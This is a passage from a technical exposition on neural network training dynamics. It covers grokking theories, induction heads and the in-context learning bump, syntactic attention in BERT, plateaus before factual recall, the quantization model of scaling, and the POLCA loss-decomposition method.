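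So a sudden drop in held-out loss need not mean the network discovered the rule at that moment. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished circuit to define their measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that this is typical of progress measures, which researchers apply in retrospect to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the drop would come, and their measures apply only to small networks on this kind of task.

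### Why the rule replaces the stored answers

A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find one in weight decay, the penalty on large weights that many developers use. With this penalty, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

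where the parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Correct answers alone do not minimise the prediction loss, because the network can still lower it by becoming more confident. Greater confidence usually takes larger weights, which the penalty opposes.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with a small parameter norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain confidence and stored answers need a norm of 20. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so it is four times as large for the stored answers. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers, even though both answer every training question correctly.

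Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it stores the answers. The researchers checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one right on all questions and the other right only on the training questions. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table affected the output. Grokking appeared when the table that was right on all questions was more efficient but slower to strengthen. When that table was less efficient, the held-out loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened equally fast, the held-out loss fell without a delay.

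The theory also predicts a critical dataset size at which memorising the examples and using a general rule are equally efficient. Memorising each new example requires larger weights, while a rule that already covers the example needs no increase. This threshold resembles the break-even point in the compression argument, with the size of the weights in place of the number of bits.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on addition tables with random answers, which no rule fits, to measure memorisation separately. The parameter norm needed for a given confidence grew with the number of examples in these networks, but not in networks that had learned the rotation rule. The norm needed varied a good deal between training runs, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

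The most surprising prediction was that grokking could be reversed. The researchers trained a network on the whole addition table until it used the rule, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. The rule still gave the right answer for every example in that part. Yet when the part was below a certain size, the network went back to memorised answers, and its accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero. They call this ungrokking. As the theory had predicted, the threshold size was nearly the same whatever the strength of the weight decay. Several other tasks gave similar results.

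Under the theory, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size can settle on a mixture of the general rule and memorised examples. The researchers looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, and at least six ended with partial generalisation. One reached 83 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the cases were rare and the theory did not strictly require them.

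Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking can happen without weight decay. The division network described above grokked without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself may have a weaker preference for efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, however, networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. The theory also does not explain why networks take longer to learn the rule than to memorise the examples.

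### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay differently. A network first computes features, quantities derived from its input, and then combines them into an answer. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay almost as they were at the random start. The output is then approximately

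f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where x is the input, w₀ the starting weights, w the current weights, and ∇f the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The network can fit the training examples by recombining its random features, but the result may not apply to new examples. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. On this account, grokking happens when a network fits its data lazily and learns useful features only later.

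This explains why the amount of data has to fall within a certain range. Suppose the task is to learn a quadratic function of 100 numbers. A lazy network needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 examples to generalise, but one that learns features needs only on the order of 100. With 1,000 examples, the network can fit its training data lazily and still have enough data to generalise once its features improve.

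Kumar and colleagues controlled the effect by multiplying the network's output by one number. If this number is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Raising it lengthened the delay and lowering it removed it, including in a copy of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also trained a simpler network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm increased, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

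The result also explains an earlier finding about the size of the starting weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Kumar and colleagues argue that large starting weights matter because they make training lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*, a 2025 position paper, therefore treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, which better starting weights would avoid.

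The two accounts explain different parts of grokking. Laziness explains the delay well, and the experiments that removed the delay are strong evidence for it. Efficiency explains which solution survives prolonged training with weight decay, and it predicted ungrokking before it was observed. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects the two accounts. It describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow phase in which the parameter norm falls, with weight decay triggering or speeding up the move to rich training. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between parameter norm and delayed generalisation as unclear. Feature learning also can't explain every case, because *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to change.

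### Text classifiers with too little data

All these networks saw the same examples many times, whereas pretraining usually goes through its data about once. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because training loss then follows held-out loss exactly.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) studies the intermediate case of real text and repeated training. Zhu, Fu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. To encourage grokking, they multiplied the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay. The network fitted nearly all the training reviews while its accuracy on new reviews stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. After about 350,000 steps, accuracy on new reviews jumped to about 87 per cent.

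The researchers define "critical data size" as the smallest number of training examples that allows good performance on new ones, which differs slightly from Varma and colleagues' definition. Below that size, the networks mainly memorised. Near it, they generalised late, and well above it, they memorised and generalised at the same time. On addition modulo 113, generalisation took about 3,500 steps at the critical size and about 500 with plenty of data, roughly the time needed to fit the training examples. Larger networks needed more data to reach the same accuracy.

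The change was more gradual with text than with arithmetic. The researchers produced grokking on Yelp reviews by training on only a tenth of the data, which reduced accuracy by only about 5 per cent compared with the full set. Varma and colleagues suggest that changes should be smoother in language because it requires many circuits, which a network probably learns at many different speeds, whereas arithmetic involves only fast memorisation and a slowly learned rule.

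These classifiers were trained very differently from language models. They predicted one label per review, made many passes over the data, and started from weights that the researchers had chosen to delay generalisation. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that abundant data hides grokking in large models. Their results more directly support the simpler conclusion that, with enough data, the delay nearly disappears.

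### A claim of grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that grokking occurs in pretraining, but at different times for different parts of the data. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

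The researchers compared ten copies of the model saved at equal intervals during pretraining. They sampled pretraining text on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. A text counted as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions. They then grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and paired groups of texts with groups of questions on similar content.

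In the pairs that Li and colleagues show from mathematics, benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching text had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking because there was no single moment when the whole model changed.

Their evidence differs from the original effect. The division network had a training loss near zero, whereas they report testing loss thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 for OLMoE. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of only about 14 per cent for the correct token. In a single pass, the loss on a text can also settle before the model has trained on that text, which the researchers acknowledge earlier studies might have counted as generalisation.

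The two curves also measure different abilities. In the arithmetic experiments, training and held-out questions came from the same table. Here, one curve shows the loss on ordinary text and the other shows accuracy on test questions after fine-tuning. A model may need to predict mathematical text fairly well before it can solve any complete problem. Accuracy would then improve later than loss, even if the model had never memorised anything.

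The grouping also makes the rise look sharper. The researchers concentrated on questions the model eventually answered reliably and sorted them by when it began to do so, so each group's accuracy must rise at about that time. They also focused on texts the model memorised early, which left more room for a later rise. The results are good evidence that benchmark performance can improve after the loss on related text has levelled off, but weaker evidence that a rule replaced stored answers.

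Li and colleagues listed the experts each text used at every layer and counted the changes needed to turn one text's list into another's. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, their lists kept becoming more alike, mostly in the early layers. Lists for mathematics did not move steadily closer to lists for code, so this was not simply a change in how the model used its experts overall. The growing similarity within groups suggests that the model was finding more computation that related texts could share.

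In each of the four areas, the distance between lists had a correlation of between −0.93 and −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, so greater similarity went with higher accuracy. Training loss correlated with accuracy much more weakly and less consistently. But each correlation is based on at most ten copies of the model, all from the period when accuracy was rising, and any quantity that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern in a much smaller mixture-of-experts model. They did not test whether altering the routing changed accuracy, so the shared routes could be a cause of better performance or just another result of longer training.

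## Sudden drops in the training loss of language models

In the arithmetic experiments on grokking, the training loss was near zero long before the held-out loss fell. Pretraining seldom repeats data, so a sudden improvement can appear in the training loss itself, as a short period when the loss falls faster than before or after. Researchers have linked such drops to models learning to copy patterns from earlier in a text, judge grammar and recall facts about named people.

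A drop shows that predictions improved, but many things change in a network at once. Three kinds of evidence can link a drop to an ability that generalises:

- **Timing.** The drop and the ability appear in the same short window, in run after run. This is the weakest evidence, because some other change could cause both.
- **Held-out performance.** The ability works on examples that were not in the training data. Otherwise the network may only have become better at storing its data.
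- **Interventions.** Researchers change the network or its training so that the supposed mechanism forms earlier, later or never, and the drop and the ability change with it.

### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. A layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It depends on another head in an earlier layer.

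Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", and each word or full stop is one token.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer searches for a position whose preceding token was "Mrs". The position of "Dursley" matches.
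3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position and makes it more probable as the next token.

A one-layer network can't do this because its attention scores depend only on the tokens at the two positions it compares. Without the earlier head, the position of "Dursley" contains no information that "Mrs" came before it.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, not just pairs that appeared in the training data. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice and checking whether a head attended to the right earlier position and made the right next token more likely. The sequence is almost certainly new to the model, so this is a strict test of generalisation, but only for copying.

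### The bump in the loss curve

In-context learning here means that a model predicts better as it sees more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing two positions:

in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures how much context helps a model by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. A more negative score means that the extra context helps more. The paper tracks this score through the training of many transformers. In models with at least two layers, the two losses differed by less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens the difference was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times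 as much probability as the 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump where it fell more steeply than before or after. Everywhere else, the loss fell more and more slowly. For large models, the window came roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

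The researchers also compared predictions for individual tokens in the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. Most of the changes involved repeated text. Models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. We would expect this mistake from a copying rule. It also shows that average loss can fall while the loss on some tokens rises.

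No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window. Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on a different dataset, and these went through the same change as the others. The team trained all the other models on the same tokens in the same order, so something in the text could have helped to make those models change at the same time.

The timing alone does not rule out that the networks learned at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. For the large models, the researchers also had only about 15 saved copies from the whole of training, so they could not date the changes precisely.

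### Moving the bump and removing the heads

To test the cause, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to build. Attention compares a query with a label, called a key, at each position. In the modified networks, each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. The mixed key carries information about the previous token, so a single layer can do what otherwise takes two. One-layer networks with this change acquired in-context learning, and deeper networks acquired it earlier than usual. The timing of the bump and of the induction heads shifted with it.

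The result rules out a fixed point in the training data as the explanation for the drop. It is weaker evidence that induction heads cause the drop, because mixed keys would also help any other mechanism that needs to know the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that bigger models may have other mechanisms.

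The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time from trained networks. In small networks made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning depended on induction heads. For most of the other heads, removal increased the measured in-context learning. The researchers suggest that damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more tokens for copying to improve. This widens the gap in loss between early and late tokens, so the measure can rise even when the model gets worse.

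Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Interactions between these and attention can contribute to in-context learning, so removing heads gives less certain results. The researchers did not run removal experiments on their largest models at all. They graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
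|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and known mechanisms |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations only |

The case for large models also rests on a few examples. In a model with 13 billion weights, a head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words when the same passage appeared in English, French and German. Another head matched lines that followed the same template, such as a month followed by an animal. It attended to the right earlier lines about 65 per cent of the time.

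These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they cover only a few tasks. Yin and Steinhardt later found that a different set of heads lets a model learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The bump is therefore better evidence about copying and completing patterns than about every ability that people call in-context learning.

### Predicting when induction heads form

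Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what determines the timing. They trained transformers on a billion tokens of English web text while varying the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). The number of updates before induction heads formed closely followed

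updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per update, it predicts about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. This may explain why earlier studies placed the change anywhere from 64 million to several billion tokens.

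The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference among models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, although the researchers themselves trained only the models with up to 350 million. The formula predicts when the heads form, so it predicts the bump in the loss only if the two keep happening at the same time.

Aoyama and colleagues separately varied how much of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens. With more repetition, induction heads formed more abruptly and became stronger. When only 30 per cent of the sequences contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The amount of repetition had no statistically significant effect on when the heads formed, but the comparison involved few runs and does not rule out an effect.

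They also generated artificial text in which they could set how often a token reappeared in a sequence (frequency) and how often it was then followed by the same token as before (reliability). At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, however often tokens reappeared. A copying rule lowers the loss only if the copied token is right often enough, so the results fit the idea that models learn the rule because it improves their predictions.

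An earlier bump does not necessarily mean better training. With the context size fixed at 1,024 tokens and the same amount of text, batches of 64 sequences gave the lowest final held-out loss. Models trained with larger batches formed induction heads in fewer updates but ended with a higher loss.

### Grammar in a model that predicts masked words

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer trained to predict a hidden 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. This task differs from next-token prediction, so the experiment is evidence about abrupt learning in language, but not directly about models such as GPT.

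Grammar helps a model predict hidden words. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the hidden word "are" has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking how often the word that received the most attention was the one a grammatical analysis would choose.

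They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

In each of three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the changes came in the same order:

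1. Attention abruptly aligned with grammatical relations as the steep drop began.
2. The alignment levelled off while the loss continued to fall quickly.
3. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply.

The abrupt changes remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, so the scoring did not create them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the attention pattern mattered by adding a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. They also fine-tuned the models and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

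| Training | Loss on masked words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The sharp rise in grammatical accuracy did not occur when the pattern was suppressed throughout training. This is good evidence that the pattern, or something closely tied to it, causes the rise. But the model still scored well above chance on BLiMP, so it must have learned some grammar in another way. The penalty also discourages attention between related words even when that attention serves purposes other than grammar.

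Rewarding the pattern throughout training did not harm grammar, but it made the loss much worse. Evidently the network needs more than attention to related words, and too much of that attention displaces other useful computation. The pattern seems to matter for acquiring grammar, but Chen and colleagues found no correlation between its strength and the abilities of ordinary BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

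The suppressed model's loss also dropped suddenly, at around 6,000 steps, without grammatical attention. The researchers think the model had found another strategy, which uses the surrounding words but relies less on their grammatical links. The loss curves alone would not show that only one of the two drops came with a sharp gain in grammar.

The two strategies appear to compete. When the researchers stopped the suppression after 3,000 steps, the grammatical pattern appeared quickly and the loss was slightly lower than with ordinary training, though this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they stopped it during the alternative drop in loss, the model did worse on every measure. When they stopped it even later, the usual spike in grammatical attention never occurred.

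### The plateau before a model recalls facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied a drop in loss that follows a long flat stretch. They invented people with unique names and gave each a birthdate, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. They then trained transformers to predict the next token of short biographies, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". A model can only recall each person's facts, because it can't work them out from facts about other people.

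Each fact could appear in 25 different wordings. For every person, the researchers used 20 of these in training and kept the other five for testing. A model that had stored only whole sentences would therefore do badly on the test. The loss on the facts went through three phases:

1. The network quickly learned which answers are possible and how common they are. With 800 equally likely cities, for example, a model that knows nothing about a particular person has a loss of ln 800, or 6.7 nats, on the birthplace.
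2. The loss stayed at this level, sometimes for much of the training run. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.
3. The loss fell as the network began to connect individual people with their facts.

The network was changing during the plateau. Earlier studies had found that when a trained model recalls a fact about a person, attention first gathers the parts of the name at its last token, feed-forward layers then look up facts about that person, and a later attention head fetches the fact needed to complete the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to the name from the position where the network has to predict the fact grew throughout the plateau.

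Researchers tested the role of attention by restarting training from the beginning with attention patterns taken from another run. The rest of the network still had to learn every fact. The plateau in the loss disappeared when the patterns came from after it. Patterns from early in training, at step 500 or 1,000, made learning slower than patterns from the untrained network. By those steps, the original network had learned to attend to words such as "native of", which indicate the kind of answer, rather than to the name.

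Zucchet and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. A network may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to them, which would explain why the plateau lasts longer when there are more people. Or gradient descent may be slow to leave a region where no small change helps much. The borrowed attention patterns removed the plateau without giving the network any extra biographies, which suggests that the missing circuit is the main obstacle. The number of people could still affect how long the circuit takes to form.

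With this drop, the model gets better at recalling facts about people in its training data, even when the wording is new. It gets worse on people it has never seen, whose facts it has no way to know. It began to give confident wrong answers about them as soon as it began to recall facts about the people in its training data. Whether the drop counts as generalisation therefore depends on whether the researchers hold out sentences about familiar people or hold out people entirely.

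The circuit seems to be reusable. A network trained first on data about a small group of people and then on data about everyone left the plateau sooner and had stored more knowledge by the end of training, especially when the full group was large. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, but too much imbalance caused overfitting.

### Why a plateau can end abruptly

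Induction heads and factual recall each depend on two parts, and neither part improves predictions without the other. Induction needs a record of the previous token and a later head that searches for that record. Recalling a fact about a person needs both the stored fact and attention to the person's name to retrieve it.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this produces a plateau followed by a drop. Suppose its output is a × b and the right output is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be half the squared error, ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then makes these changes at each step:

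new a = a + 0.1 × (1 − ab) × b

new b = b + 0.1 × (1 − ab) × a

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. If both start at 0.01, training goes like this:

| Step | a and b | Output (a × b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.172 | 0.030 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 0.417 | 0.174 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.782 | 0.611 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.00 |

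The weights grow by almost 10 per cent at every step until about step 30, but the loss hardly changes because their product is still tiny. The loss then falls almost to zero within the next 30 steps. The drop starts when the same steady growth has made the product large enough to affect the output, without any separate event to trigger it.

Fixing b at 1 from the beginning removes the plateau. The error then shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the loss falls to 0.06 after ten steps. Zucchet and colleagues did something similar by supplying finished attention patterns, as did Olsson and colleagues by building access to the previous token into the keys.

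If a and b both start at zero, neither can change, because a change in one has no effect while the other is zero. The loss is flat at this point, called a saddle point, but falls if both weights move together. Starting closer to it lengthens the plateau, and starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds about 24 steps. More parts lengthen the plateau much further. With three weights of 0.01, each grows by only 0.1 per cent at the first step, compared with 10 per cent when there are two.

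Real networks have many copies of each kind of part and other ways to lower the loss in the meantime, so the example explains the shape of a drop but not its timing. It also doesn't distinguish rules from stored answers, because the curve would look the same whether the two weights stood for the two halves of a copying rule or for a stored fact and the attention that retrieves it.

### Small models and short plateaus

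Abrupt learning does not require a large network, since it occurs even in the two-weight model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for it in a transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They report that the length and variety of the words the network produced, and how many were correctly formed, changed suddenly early in training. Neither the training loss nor the held-out loss showed a matching drop.

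This is weaker evidence than the studies of induction heads or grammar, because it relies on timing and on measures of whole words. One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, just as one wrong token meant failing the 100-token task described earlier, so a steady improvement in letter accuracy can look like a jump in word accuracy.

Another small experiment, by Edelman and colleagues, gives clearer evidence of generalisation. They trained transformers on sequences made from two to eight distinct symbols, using different probabilities in each sequence for which symbol follows which. A network could not store those probabilities, so it had to estimate them from each new sequence. The networks moved through distinct phases, first guessing uniformly, then using how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and finally using which symbol had tended to follow which. The last phase relied on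 induction heads.

A shorter plateau can come with worse generalisation. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues that also used sequences generated from such probabilities. In that experiment, less varied training tasks shortened the plateau, but the resulting solutions worked less well on unfamiliar sequences.

In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the length of the plateau depended more on the training data than on the size of the model. They suggest that some abilities may seem to appear only in large models because developers train those models for longer. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads is consistent with this, since it does not include model size. But Zucchet and colleagues' largest model had only 400 million weights, and both studies examined abilities that small networks can learn, so their results may not extend to harder ones.

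## Why the overall loss curve is smooth

Induction heads leave a visible bump in the loss, but most of a pretraining curve is smooth. It could be smooth because networks learn nearly everything gradually, or because they learn many things abruptly at different times and each one affects too few tokens to change the average noticeably. Researchers have to look at the losses on individual tokens and at individual abilities to tell which explanation is right.

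### What a scaling law predicts

The average loss is so regular that developers can estimate it before they train a model. They use a scaling law, such as the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the entropy of text, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. If an exponent is small, its term shrinks slowly. For example, if α were 0.083, ten times as many weights would reduce A/N^α by only 17 per cent.

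The formula has no term for arithmetic, grammar or any other ability, so it can't predict which ability will appear next.

### Many small jumps in one average

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how abrupt learning could produce this smooth curve. They make three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not.
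2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The share of tokens that use the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), so a few quanta are very common and most are rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and each token depends on exactly one skill. The shares are then proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These add up to about 1.645, and dividing each by that total gives the shares in the table. The loss on a token is 5 bits before the network learns the skill it depends on and 1 bit afterwards.

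| Skills learned | Tokens that use the newest skill (%) | Average loss (bits) | Fall in average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.00 | – |
| 1 | 60.8 | 2.57 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 1.96 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 1.69 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 0.10 |

Each skill suddenly lowers the loss on its own tokens by 4 bits, but the average loss falls by less each time. The hundredth skill lowers it by only 0.00024 bits. Once the network has learned many skills, the average is close to 1 + 2.43/n, where n is the number of skills learned. This is a smooth power law, like the terms in the scaling law. With an α of 0.083, even the most common skill would apply to only about 8 per cent of tokens, so the early drops would be much smaller too.

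The model also connects n to the size of the network and the amount of data. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a network with ten times as many weights can hold ten times as many skills. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, adding data helps less than adding weights, because the next skills are rarer. With α equal to 1, a network trained on ten times as much data learns only about 3.2 times as many skills.

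Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input contained a code for the subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to predict whether the number of ones among three bits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

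### The losses of individual tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language by measuring the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million held-out tokens. The average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, although the largest did not fit the trend. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average.

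The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe these cases with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one skill, and a polygenic token depends on several, each of which lowers the loss a little. A polygenic token can therefore have a smooth loss curve even if the network learns every skill abruptly.

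This makes the theory hard to test, because both sharp and gradual curves are compatible with it. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites somewhat stronger evidence from a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who followed a million held-out tokens through five pretraining runs. Sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens recurred at consistent points across the runs, which random noise would not explain.

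Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, putting two tokens together if their losses had similar gradients. They reasoned that predictions made by the same part of the network should require changes to the same weights. One group contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. The researchers estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it.

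### How POLCA divides a change in loss

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses the problem of polygenic tokens by splitting up each token's loss as well as the average loss. Its method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), treats a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point, and any movement is a sum of movements along separate directions.

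1. The researchers save copies of the network throughout training.
2. At regular intervals, they find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already on their list. They later discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole of training.
3. For each token and each direction, they estimate how much the movement between two saved copies changed the loss. The estimate is the slope of the token's loss along that direction, multiplied by the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
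4. They add up these changes to get a separate loss curve for each token along each direction.
5. Within each direction, they group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and 1.5 along another, and the weights move 0.1 along each. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15. The token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.05, which hides most of the improvement along the first direction.

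### Carrying in arithmetic, and grammar in English

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer was a token. Some digits require the network to carry a 1 from the column to the right, as in 47 + 25, where the units add up to 12.

When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the position of the digit in the answer, because the network learned different positions at different times. The groups did not separate out carrying. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of tokens involved one, close to the 45 to 50 per cent expected in the tens and hundreds places if the digits are random. With POLCA, one direction separated out the thousands digit and another separated out carrying. The table compares several ways of dividing the loss.

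| Division of the loss | Highest share of carries in a group (%) | Groups with a late breakthrough (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 0 |
| By individual weights | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| By random directions | 90.2 | 3.1 |
| POLCA | 97.3 | 35.5 |

Random directions found carrying nearly as well as POLCA did, so most of that improvement came from dividing the loss, not from the choice of directions. Grouping tokens separately in many directions also gives more chances to produce one very pure group. The choice of directions mattered much more for finding late breakthroughs, which are those after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. But the researchers date a breakthrough by the point where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, even if the bend is slight. The 35.5 per cent figure therefore measures when the groups changed, not how abruptly they changed.

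They then trained a transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and examined 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions left after the discards, 22 had at least one group that a short grammatical label could describe. In one group, the network had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had a group of noun phrases that rename what came before, as in "Paris, the capital", and a group of similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. When the loss fell for one of these groups, it tended to rise for the other, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. Several groups changed suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

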